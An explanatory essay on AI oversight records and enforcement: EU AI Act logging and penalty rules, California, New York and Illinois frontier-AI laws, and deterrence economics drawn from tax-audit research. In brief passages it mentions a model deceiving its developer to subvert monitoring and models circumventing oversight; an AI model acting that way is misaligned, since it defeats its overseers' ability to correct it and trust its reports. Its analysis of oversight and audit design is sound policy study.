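# Do oversight records that are inspected only after harm keep AI companies honest?

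## What AI companies must record, and when anyone checks it

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence keep records of how people supervise their systems. They write and store most of these records themselves, and outsiders read them only under certain conditions. Since 2024, legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on what companies must record, who may see the records, and what a company must pay if they are false.

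A log is a dated record of events, kept by the company whose conduct it describes. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little step-by-step instruction, is about to change some live software. This line appears in the company's log: "a reviewer approved this action at 14:02." The line is an oversight claim, a statement by a company that people or systems supervised an AI system in a stated way. A reader could take it to mean any of three claims, each harder to check than the last.

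### Three claims in one log entry

On the narrowest reading, an approval entry means only that somebody using a reviewer's account pressed a button at 14:02. An inspector can compare the entry with sign-in records, the reviewer's working hours, and the time the change took effect. The company may control all of these too, in which case the inspector is only checking the company's records against one another. Still, several false records that agree are harder to make than one, and sometimes an outside firm holds some of the evidence, for example because it runs the sign-in service. A verifiable claim is one that an inspector can test against evidence its author does not control, and the claim that an approval occurred can come close to meeting that definition.

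The entry also doesn't prove that the reviewer examined the matter, though a reader may assume it does. Timing can rule out a proper review but can hardly confirm one. If the request reached the reviewer's screen two seconds before the approval, nobody read four hundred lines of code. If the gap was ten minutes, the reviewer may have studied the code or done something else. Thokozile Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, gave the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Phiri asked whether the organisation could still establish, six months later, what the clinician saw, which version of the model made the recommendation, and whether it was still possible to intervene. A commenter, Royce Priem, added that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision and are lost unless they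 are captured then. Neither writer offers data, but little is needed to show that even an honest company may be unable to prove that its reviewer looked.

The most ambitious reading of the 14:02 entry is that the review would have caught an error had there been one. The entry is almost no evidence for this, because if the agent's action was harmless, a careful reviewer and a careless one would have left the same line in the log. To test the claim, an inspector would have to give reviewers known errors and count how many they stop.

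In some cases, the answer is likely to be "few". Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that watching in real time as language models change code in complex systems is not meaningful oversight, because even the people who develop such a system often do not understand what a change will do. A second reviewer helps if the first simply made a mistake, but not if both lack the understanding needed to find that type of fault. Inspectors face the same limit because, as Manheim and Homewood note, auditing a log for past errors works only if the audit can identify what happened.

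So the entry can be literally true and still misleading. Manheim and Homewood describe automated systems in which people are present "to check a box", with no real room for their own judgement. The log of such a system could be accurate to the second and still lead a reader to think that someone had exercised judgement.

How much this matters depends on when somebody reads the entry. The trigger is the event that legally or in practice sets off an inspection. A reactive audit is an inspection that begins only after a harm, an incident or a complaint. A random audit is an inspection of records chosen by lot, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Whoever writes the 14:02 entry has to allow for somebody reading it on any day of the year if audits are random, but if they are reactive, it will be read only if that action, or something near it, leads to trouble.

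### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its heaviest record-keeping duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or that authorities use in migration cases. These duties apply to providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and to deployers, who use it in their work. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers anyone who places a system on the EU market, even if they are established outside the EU.

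The European Commission's *Article 12* page says high-risk systems must technically allow for the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, a reprint of that part of the Act, the logs must help people identify situations in which a system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The reprinted text of *Article 12* requires logs to identify the people who verified the results for only one kind of system, software that uses faces or other bodily traits to identify people at a distance. For other high-risk systems, the Act does not explicitly require an entry like the one at 14:02.

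Under Article 19, providers must keep these automatic logs for at least six months, so far as the logs are under their control. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation, the description of their quality management and similar papers available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. If a harm comes to light a year later, the company must still be able to show inspectors the document that describes how its reviewers work, but it may lawfully have deleted the log of what they did.

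Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too readily, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties go well beyond requiring that someone give approval. But Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, which is the evidence an inspector would need most.

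For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own compliance before sale, with no outside body involved. After that, a national authority can request records under Article 21 of the EU AI Act. It must give reasons for the request, but it does not have to wait for an accident. The provider must then hand over the documentation that demonstrates compliance and give access to the logs it controls.

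Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to the authority of the country where it happened. The report is normally due at most 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but the limit is ten days for a death and two days for the gravest disruptions. The provider then investigates, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could compromise a later inquiry into the causes.

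Under Article 99, a company that gives a national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for breaching the duties themselves, including the duty to keep logs, is €15 million or 3%. Oddly, misleading the authority about a log carries a lower maximum on its own than keeping no log, although a company that fabricated a log could in principle face both charges.

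None of the logging and oversight duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them days before that date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which contain Articles 12, 14, 18, 19, 21 and 26, will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate. Article 73 is outside the postponed sections, but it concerns high-risk systems, and the article that defines those was postponed, so Article 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027.

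The developers of the most capable models fall mainly under another part of the Act, on general-purpose AI models. ComplexDiscovery reported after the final vote on the Omnibus that the full enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, would still begin on 2 August 2026 as planned, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists an expansion of that role among the changes. Since that date the Commission has been able to demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance (Article 91), to evaluate the model itself or with outside experts (Article 92), and to restrict the model or order its withdrawal (Article 93). Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and one of the listed grounds is intentionally or negligently supplying misleading information. The Act does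 not require these developers to log human approvals, but if a company keeps such a log, the power to demand further information looks wide enough to cover it.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American laws rely first on commitments that companies publish. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, the company's internal governance and the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule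 it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. SB 53 does not require developers to keep a log of who approved what.

The law does prohibit any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make one about whether it follows its own framework. The ban does not apply to a statement "made in good faith" that was also "reasonable under the circumstances". This exception would do little to protect a company that invents an approval, since nobody does that in good faith. It is much more likely to protect a company that wrongly claims a review would have caught an error, because that is a judgement a company can make sincerely and on plausible grounds and still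 get wrong.

It is less clear that the 14:02 entry, which sits unread in an internal log, is a "statement". The ban is not limited to published documents, but a court would find it easier to apply it to a public claim based on these entries, such as "trained reviewers approve every high-risk action".

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Three of its four categories need death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. One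 part of the definition also bears directly on oversight records. A cyberattack by a model counts as a catastrophic risk under one heading only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A log full of approvals therefore gives a company an argument that the event falls outside that heading, and the company writes the log. (A separate heading covers models that evade control, so the argument would not always succeed.)

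Employees can report a problem before it causes harm. Under SB 53, developers may not prevent staff responsible for managing these risks from reporting a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior with power over the matter, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If a worker shows in court that a report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. An employee's report is the most likely way for an outsider to learn that a reviewer never read something logged as approved.

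Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that breaks the ban on false statements faces no fine under it.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the cap from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) scored the bill as it stood that August and found a duty to retain audit reports for five years and a rule on the integrity of auditors, neither of which is in the final act.

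New York took a similar path. Negotiators replaced much of the original text with California's and dropped the requirement for outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same ban on false statements and the same exception. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred. The act has no whistleblower section of its own, but New York has a standing regulator, an office in the Department of Financial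 Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, including information after an incident. The office could use these powers to make oversight stricter than the act's text requires.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) restores outside audits. It also repeats most of California's provisions and has New York's 72-hour deadline and penalties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier models. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's framework and disclosure rules. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

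The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The audit report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and explain the method. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also receive the redacted copy, but the act gives them no right to demand the full report.

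### Who reads the record, and when

| Rule | Who writes the record | Who holds it | Who may read it | What triggers reading | Maximum cost of a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The provider; the system generates the logs | Provider and deployer: logs for six months or more. Provider: documents for ten years | National authorities | A reasoned request or a serious incident | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading an authority; €15 million or 3% for breaching the duty itself |
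| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (enforceable since August 2026) | The model's developer | The developer | The European Commission | The Commission's own request or evaluation | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The developer | The developer; the Office of Emergency Services holds incident reports and risk summaries | The public: the framework and model reports. The state: what the developer sends. No right to inspect the rest without an investigation or lawsuit | An incident, a whistleblower's report or a lawsuit | $1 million per violation; nothing if in good faith and reasonable |
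| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | The developer; the Department of Financial Services holds incident reports and risk summaries | As in California | An incident, a complaint or a lawsuit | $1 million, then $3 million; same exception |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | The developer; the auditor writes the audit report | The developer | The auditor: all necessary materials. State and public: a redacted report | The calendar, once a year; also incidents and complaints | $1 million, then $3 million; same exception |

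California's and New York's laws are purely reactive. Companies send the states their own summaries on a regular schedule, but neither act provides for anyone to check those claims against the underlying records until an incident, a complaint or a lawsuit gives a reason to. An attorney general could use general investigative powers sooner, but neither act requires it.

Under the EU's AI Act, an authority may ask for records whenever it has reasons to, without waiting for harm. However, the Act does not specify how many companies an authority must check or how often. Authorities can already use this power for general-purpose models, but they will not be able to use it for high-risk systems for at least a year.

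Illinois's law is purely reactive until 2028, when the first audits of every large developer fall due. The audits will be scheduled rather than random, so each company will know when the auditor is coming. None of the five regimes in the table uses random audits.

An Illinois auditor could thus be the first outsider with a legal duty to look behind the 14:02 entry when nothing has gone wrong. The auditor must decide whether the company "substantially complied" with the law, including its own framework. If the framework promises only that a reviewer will approve each high-risk action, a log of genuine approvals shows that the company kept its promise, whether or not the reviewers read anything. The auditor could also test the reviewers themselves as part of the required assessment of internal controls, but the act does not require this.

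## When a false record pays: the arithmetic of inspection after harm

A company tempted to fake an oversight record faces a choice that economists have long studied in criminals and taxpayers. Gary Becker published the standard account in 1968, in an essay reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). In his account, a person commits an offence if it promises more expected utility than any other use of the same time and resources. Someone who cares only about average gains and losses will therefore offend if the gain exceeds the chance of conviction multiplied by the punishment.

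Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the idea to tax returns in 1972. In their model, as Sandmo later restated it in *An Evasive Topic*, a taxpayer hides some income if t > p × θ, where t is the tax rate, p is the probability of discovery and θ is the penalty rate on hidden income. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, hiding income pays whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. Since real audit rates are well below one in ten, the model seems to predict that almost everybody cheats.

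Sandmo offers several reasons why they might not. Taxpayers may overestimate the risk. Employers report most wages directly to the authority, which makes hiding them pointless. Some people would also feel guilty, which works like an extra tax on evasion. So the inequality shows when a lie is profitable, but some people will still refuse to tell it. The same must be true of some AI companies, but a rule that relies on their conscience leaves them with higher costs than their less scrupulous competitors.

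### The expected cost of a false entry

Suppose a company employs people to review the changes that AI agents make to live software. Examining the changes properly costs $2 million a year more than having the same people click "approve". The company chooses the cheaper option and logs every change as reviewed.

Call the saving c. If outsiders inspect records only after harm, the company pays for its falsehood only if three things happen. There must be a harm, with probability h. The harm must lead to an inspection, with probability a. The inspection must then expose the falsehood, with probability d, the detection probability. If the sanction is F, the false entry pays when

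c > h × a × d × F

Suppose the chance of harm is 1% a year, the chance of inspection after a harm is 50%, the chance of detection is 30%, and the fine is $1 million, California's maximum for one violation. The expected sanction is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.3 × $1 million, or $1,500, against a saving of $2 million. The fine would have to be about $1.33 billion for the expected sanction to equal the saving.

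These figures are invented, and some of them probably overstate how well the law deters false records. Given how narrowly California defines a critical safety incident, the yearly chance of one at a given company may be far below 1%. A prosecutor could try to count every false entry as a separate violation, but would need more than 1,300 of them to bring the total fine to $1.33 billion. Fines that grow with the company deter better. The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide turnover, passes $1.33 billion once turnover exceeds about $44 billion.

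Better inspection alone would not make the $1 million fine a deterrent. Even if harm, inspection and detection were all certain, the company would pay $1 million, keep $2 million, and still profit.

Raising the fine could make up for a low chance of being caught if offenders responded only to the product of probability and punishment. Becker showed that the state could then save money on police and courts by catching very few offenders and punishing those few severely. But Becker also cited studies of seven serious crimes in which offenders usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. If companies are similar, a rare fine of $1.33 billion would deter them less than we would expect from multiplying d by F. Judges and juries may also hesitate to convict when the punishment is very harsh, in which case raising F lowers d. As Sandmo points out,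 discovery is not the same as conviction, so d must account for every step from an inspector's suspicion to a ruling that stands.

If d is zero, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, and no fine is large enough. This is a real possibility for oversight records, because an inspector may catch an invented approval but has little chance of showing that a reviewer did not read the code or could not have found a fault in it. Unfortunately, the fakery that carries the least risk also saves the most money. A company saves little by inventing an approval, since paying someone to press a button costs almost nothing, but it saves much more by not paying for an attentive and competent reviewer.

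Inspection is easy to confuse with detection because governments publish audit rates but can only guess at what the audits missed. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) note that the chance of detection is typically lower than the chance of audit. In their Danish experiment, audits found an evasion rate of 37% on income reported only by the taxpayer and 0.3% on income also reported by employers, banks and others.

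Inspectors can also make the opposite mistake and condemn an honest record. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two economists at Harvard Law School, worked out what this does to deterrence. If e is the chance that an inspection wrongly finds a true entry false, then an honest company also faces an expected fine, and only the difference gives it a reason to be honest. Adapted to the reactive case, the result of Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, is that the deterrent shrinks to

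h × a × (d − e) × F

An inspector who sees a ten-minute gap between request and approval may be unable to tell whether the reviewer spent it reading. If the inspector fines every company with such a gap, d and e are equal and the fine does not deter false records, because honest and dishonest companies alike pay it after an accident. A tougher inspector helps only if the evidence separates the honest companies from the others.

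### Liability for the harm itself

The inequality so far leaves out the best argument for waiting until something goes wrong. A company that skips real oversight makes harm more likely, and it may have to pay for the harm as well as for the lie. Let h0 be the chance of harm with proper review, h1 the chance without it, and L the damages the company would owe. The false entry now pays only when

c > h1 × a × d × F + (h1 − h0) × L

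Suppose proper review halves the chance of harm, from 1% to 0.5%, and damages would be $500 million. The added term is 0.005 × $500 million, or $2.5 million, which is more than the $2 million saving, so the company does better by paying for the review. Damages of about $400 million would be enough to change the company's choice, less than a third of the fine needed for the same effect. Under strict liability, where the company must pay for harm no matter how careful it was, nobody has to prove that the log was false, so the added term applies even if d is zero.

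Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations in choosing between liability after harm and rules set beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anybody will sue, and what the system costs to run. Liability often does better on the first and last. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, formalizes the point about knowledge. A regulator who cannot distinguish dangerous firms from safe ones must set a single standard. The best single standard suits a firm of average risk, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little. Under liability, each firm chooses its own level of care based on what it knows about its own risk.

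This argument is strong for AI. A developer knows which of its agents can alter a live payment system and which can only draft emails, but a legislator doesn't. A rule requiring approval for every action would spread reviewers thinly across both kinds of agent. Liability also costs the state little in years when no harm occurs, and a company can't reduce its liability with paperwork that leaves the risk unchanged. In Shavell's model, if injured parties always sue and firms can always pay, liability alone leads every firm to take the right amount of care, and regulation adds nothing.

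Both conditions can fail. A firm in the model weighs the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by the smaller of the harm and its own assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of somebody with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage and will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions, because it cannot lose more than it has. In the software example, a company worth $200 million would treat $500 million of damages as $200 million. The liability term falls to $1 million, half of what the company saves by skipping the review.

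Insurance could in principle close this gap, since an insured company pays for large harms in advance through its premium. But someone with $30,000 in assets who buys $100,000 of coverage spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on others. Shavell shows that people and firms with few assets may rationally refuse to buy insurance. If they do buy it, the insurer must be able to observe how careful they are, or the coverage will weaken their incentive to take care. Shavell gives the example of an insurer that cannot tell how well a utility trains the operators of its nuclear plant. An insurer that set its premium by reading an AI company's own log of approvals would have much the same problem.

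The chance of a lawsuit matters just as much. Shavell observes that victims may not sue when a harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread thinly over many people, as with some damage to health and the environment. If only one harm in ten were traced to the software company, its expected liability would fall from $2.5 million to $250,000. A court could make up for this by multiplying damages by ten in the cases it sees, but that would mean a judgment of $5 billion, which would again exceed the company's assets.

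Honesty may be in the company's interest but not in the interest of the person who decides how the reviewers work. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's costs gets part of the saving now. If the harm surfaces five years later, the shareholders pay for it, and perhaps a successor loses a job. Raising L does little to deter a manager who expects to have left by then, unless the law or a contract can make that manager pay personally.

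Many liability claims also depend on whether the defendant was careless. Under this negligence rule, a company that took proper care owes nothing, even if harm occurs. Shavell notes that this gives companies a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because care removes all of their liability and not just part of the risk, and that limited assets therefore weaken the incentive less. In the example, taking care would save the company an expected $5 million (1% of $500 million), twice the figure under strict liability.

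But this assumes that the court can tell how careful the company was, and the company's log may be the main evidence. If the court sees through a false log only 30% of the time, the expected liability drops to $1.5 million, and skipping the review pays again. The liability term, which was supposed to deter the company even if nobody read the log, now depends on d. The false entry that saved the company money on reviewers also becomes its defence in court.

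Shavell concludes that liability and regulation usually work best together, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need, because liability leads the riskier firms to exceed it. If lawsuits are rare enough or firms' assets small enough, liability adds nothing and safety depends on the standard alone. But the model assumes that every firm meets the standard. That is reasonable when the standard requires a fence around a machine, but much less so when it requires human oversight, because the regulator may see little except what the company wrote down.

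### Random inspection and the trouble with keeping it up

If waiting for harm makes inspection too rare, one alternative is to inspect everybody, but inspections cost money. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied contracts between two parties when only one knows the outcome and proving it to the other is expensive. For instance, a firm that borrows money knows its own profits, but the lender does not. With a fixed rule for when to check, the best contract looks like an ordinary loan. The firm pays a set amount, and the lender examines its books only if the firm says it cannot pay. Similarly, an insurer investigates when a customer files a claim. In both cases, the reports that get checked are the ones a liar would want to make.

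Townsend then showed that checking at random can leave both sides better off than the best fixed rule. The reason is easy to see. If inspectors check a fraction q of reports, lying does not pay as long as q × d × F is at least c, so the necessary fraction is

q = c / (d × F)

When the sanction is ten times the gain and an inspection always reveals the truth, checking one report in ten is enough. An authority can inspect even fewer if it rewards those it inspects and finds truthful. With a reward R, an exposed liar forgoes R as well as paying F, so the condition becomes q × d × (F + R) ≥ c. Rewards are useful when the offender can't pay a large fine.

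Random audits can be targeted. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) considers an authority that hands out money or some other divisible good to people who all want as much as possible, and that can audit only some of them. The best scheme directs its random audits at people whose reports exceed a cutoff. For oversight records, the suspicious reports are the flattering ones. A dishonest company would also claim that trained reviewers examined every change, yet under a law that triggers inspection only after harm, nobody examines that claim until something breaks.

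An authority that promises random audits has trouble keeping the promise. If the audits work and every company tells the truth, each further inspection costs money and finds nothing, so a finance ministry looking for savings will ask why it continues. Once companies expect the inspections to stop, lying becomes profitable again. If an inspection costs k, and inspectors continue only while fines cover their costs, the share of false records can't settle below k / (d × F). With inspections at $50,000, a fine (F) of $1 million and a detection rate (d) of 30%, that share is one in six.

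This calculation treats fines as the only benefit of an audit, a mistake a budget office might also make. A legislature can take the decision away from whoever would be tempted to cancel audits, either by fixing their number in law or by giving the programme to an official whose pay depends on carrying it out. Illinois's yearly audits resemble the first option, although a fixed date removes the surprise.

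### When silence counts as bad news

Regulators might hope to avoid much of this expense by relying on people to assume the worst about a company that will not describe its oversight. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained separately in 1981 when this works.

In a simple model, companies test their reviewers with planted errors. The share of errors that reviewers catch is spread evenly across companies from 0% to 100%, and any company can prove its figure to outsiders at no cost. If nobody publishes, a reader assumes the average, 50%, so every company above 50% gains by publishing. The silent companies then average 25%, so those above 25% publish too. In general, if the silent companies range from zero to v, a reader assumes v / 2, and every company between v / 2 and v gains by publishing. This continues until readers assume that a silent company's reviewers catch 0% of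 errors.

The argument fails if companies can publish figures without proof. A company whose reviewers catch 10% of errors can write "95%" as easily as one whose reviewers do catch that many. Readers learn to ignore the number, so good companies gain nothing by publishing it, and readers can no longer infer anything from a company's silence. They go back to assuming 50% for every company. A law that makes companies describe their oversight can therefore produce many descriptions that give readers very little information.

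Some honest companies may have no proof because they didn't record the facts when they made a decision. A reader who knows this can't conclude from a company's silence that its results were bad, so companies with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for companies with poor records. Making proof easy and routine to produce would help inspectors catch liars, and it would also put pressure on companies that are never inspected, because they would lose their innocent excuse for saying nothing.

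### Lower penalties for confession

An authority can also offer a lighter penalty to a company that admits its records are false. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an offender who confesses pays r for certain. One who keeps quiet pays s with probability p. Confession pays if

r ≤ p × s

If the authority sets r equal to p × s, the offence costs the same on average as before, so deterrence does not change. But the authority saves the cost of investigating the people who come forward. Early confession may also limit the damage. Kaplow and Shavell mention toxic spills, which are easier to contain when reported promptly. A company that admits its reviewers have stopped reading could presumably fix the problem before an agent does something irreversible.

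Reactive inspection makes this bargain very hard to offer. In the $2 million example, the chance that anyone exposes the falsehood is 0.15% a year, so a company looking one year ahead will confess only if the penalty for confessing is $1,500 or less. Even if the $1 million fine were halved for companies that come forward, confessing would cost more than 300 times the expected cost of silence. Kaplow and Shavell likewise criticize real laws for often giving only modest reductions when the chance of punishment is well below 100%.

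Once a harm has occurred, the chance of exposure is a × d, or 15%, and the company should be willing to pay up to $150,000 to settle. Once inspectors have arrived, the chance rises to 30% and the amount to $300,000. A fixed discount of 80% would therefore attract no confessions before a harm or just after it, but many once inspectors had arrived. Kaplow and Shavell accordingly recommend the largest reductions for people who confess while the authorities have little evidence.

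Even a well-designed discount for confessing cannot deter a company from lying if the expected penalty was already too low. If a company that lied would pay $1,500 on average by staying silent and $1,500 by confessing, it may as well confess, but its expected penalty for lying is still $1,500.

### The incentive to record less

A company worried about liability does not have to lie. It can keep a thinner log. Suppose that, if a harm occurs, an honest and detailed log would raise the chance of a court holding the company liable by an amount m. It might show a two-second approval, or a reviewer's objection that a manager overruled. The expected cost of keeping the log is

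h × m × L

With a 1% chance of harm, damages of $500 million and a 20-point increase in the chance of losing, the log costs the company $1 million a year on average. The company is better off without it unless the log has other benefits worth that much, such as finding faults early. If the company's reviewers do their job well, the log may lower its chance of losing in court, which would make m negative. The incentive to stop keeping records is therefore strongest where they would be most worth reading, at companies whose reviewers do their job badly.

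The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen made a related point about corporate crime in 1994. If a company is liable for its employees' crimes whatever it does to prevent them, looking harder for those crimes also makes the state more likely to find them and convict the company. Ordinary offenders also know that a missing record can help them. Becker remarked that cash has an advantage over cheques in illegal dealings "because no record of a transaction remains". He noted that currency in the United States had grown from 5% of consumer spending in 1929 to 8% in 1965, despite the spread of credit cards. Becker attributed this growth to a rise in illegal activity, which is plausible but hard to establish from a ratio.

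A legislature can change this calculation by requiring the log and penalizing companies that don't have one. If the penalty is N, the chance that inspectors impose it is a, and they look for the log only after a harm, the company compares m × L with a × N. The probability of harm doesn't affect the comparison, because both costs arise only if harm occurs. With the figures above, m × L is $100 million. A $15 million penalty imposed half the time comes to $7.5 million, so the company would still rather have no log. A court could do more by presuming that a company with no log was careless, but it can hardly presume this if no rule required the log.

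California's SB 53 doesn't require such a log, but it gives companies a reason to keep a flattering one, because recorded approvals support the argument that a model's cyberattack happened under meaningful human oversight. Recording how long the reviewer looked or what they doubted could only weaken that argument, so a cautious lawyer might well advise the company to record only the approvals. An inspector who read that log after a disaster might find no false statement to expose, because every entry could be true.

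## What tax audits can detect: the role of independent records

Tax authorities also rely on what people report about themselves, and they examine few of those reports closely. Danish officials took part in a large experiment in 2007, when they audited 4.2% of individual tax returns. They rarely imposed fines because it was hard to tell fraud from an honest mistake. Thorough audits of a random sample found that only about 1.8% of net income was unreported, much less than the Allingham–Sandmo model would predict with so few audits and fines.

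The main reason is that the authority already knew what most people earned. A third-party report gives the authority the same facts from someone other than the taxpayer, such as an employer or a bank. A computer compares it with the taxpayer's own figure, so an employee who declares half a salary gets caught even if no official opens the return. This matching removes h and a from the inequality for false records, because the comparison happens every year whether or not anything has gone wrong. It also brings d, the detection probability, close to 1 for any income the reports cover.

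Kleven and colleagues built this into the standard model. Let p be the chance that the authority detects hidden income, f the fine as a share of the evaded tax, and ε the percentage by which p rises when hidden income rises by 1%. A taxpayer who cares only about average gains will hide more income as long as

p × (1 + f) × (1 + ε) < 1

Suppose p is 5% and the fine equals the evaded tax, so f is 1. If p stays at 5% however much the taxpayer hides, then ε is zero, the left-hand side is 0.1, and the taxpayer gains by hiding everything. But if hiding a little more would mean contradicting an employer's report, p rises steeply, and the income already hidden is also more likely to be found. Once ε reaches 9, the left-hand side is 1 and the taxpayer stops. The chance of detection is still only 5%, because the taxpayer has hidden only the income that is safe to hide.

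### The Danish experiment

The sample consisted of 25,020 employees (including pensioners and the unemployed) and 17,764 self-employed people. The tax authority chose half of them at random and checked every item on their returns, which took 21% of its audit resources that year. It did not audit the other half, even when a return would normally have attracted attention. Nobody knew when filing that they would be audited, and the auditors did not tell people afterwards that they had been part of a study.

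These audits found evasion rates of 0.3% for income that third parties reported and 37% for self-reported income. The overall rate was low because third parties reported about 95% of net income. The remaining 5% accounted for 87% of the evasion that auditors detected.

These figures are from the 2010 working paper. The abstract of the version that Kleven and colleagues published in 2011 describes the result in words, with evasion "close to zero" for third-party income and "substantial" for self-reported income. The 37% may also overstate evasion, because it is a share of net self-reported income, a small total in which losses and deductions nearly cancel out earnings. The gap is still large for positive items alone, such as fees and dividends, where the rates were 15.8% for self-reported income and 0.2% for third-party income.

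In another respect, the self-reported figure is too low, because auditors could count only the evasion they detected, and self-reported income often leaves little evidence for them to find. Kleven and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds and expect true evasion to be even more concentrated in self-reported income. Auditors of oversight logs will face the same uncertainty. If they find few false entries, there may be few, or the auditors may be unable to recognize them.

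The experiment gives some reason to doubt that self-employed people are simply more willing to cheat than people with salaries. They hid 11.6% of the business income that nobody else reported, but 0.9% of the business income that someone else had also reported, such as a firm that had hired them as contractors. Information about people's self-reported income, together with the tax authority's own warning flags, accounted for about 17% of the variation in whose returns needed correcting. Social and economic traits such as sex, church membership and employer size accounted for about 2%.

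Employers deduct tax before paying wages, which leaves employees with nothing to evade. This probably doesn't explain the low evasion on income reported by third parties, because the rate was only 2.1% even when the third party deducted no tax. The experiment did not assign third-party reporting at random, so some other difference between types of income could matter too, but it would have to be large to explain such a gap.

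Wei Cui, a legal scholar, rejects this account of why people pay. According to *New Paper on Tax Enforcement and Corporate Malfeasance*, a post on the tax-law blog Surly Subgroup, Cui argued in 2018 that governments' access to third-party information does not explain the success of modern tax administration. Cui credits business firms, which are "pro-social" and foster compliance. The Danish figures can't settle this dispute, because an employer's report exposes a dishonest employee only if the employer is honest. Kleven and colleagues assume that employers and employees do not collude, but accept that they might in small firms. So a record kept by somebody else is reliable only if that person has no reason to help the person being checked lie.

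### What audits and warning letters changed

The following year, the people the Danish authority had audited raised their reported net income by 2,554 kroner (about $500) more than those it had not audited, which was 45% of the average amount that the audits had found missing. Self-reported income made up 91% of the increase. Income that third parties reported did not change significantly, presumably because people already knew they couldn't hide it.

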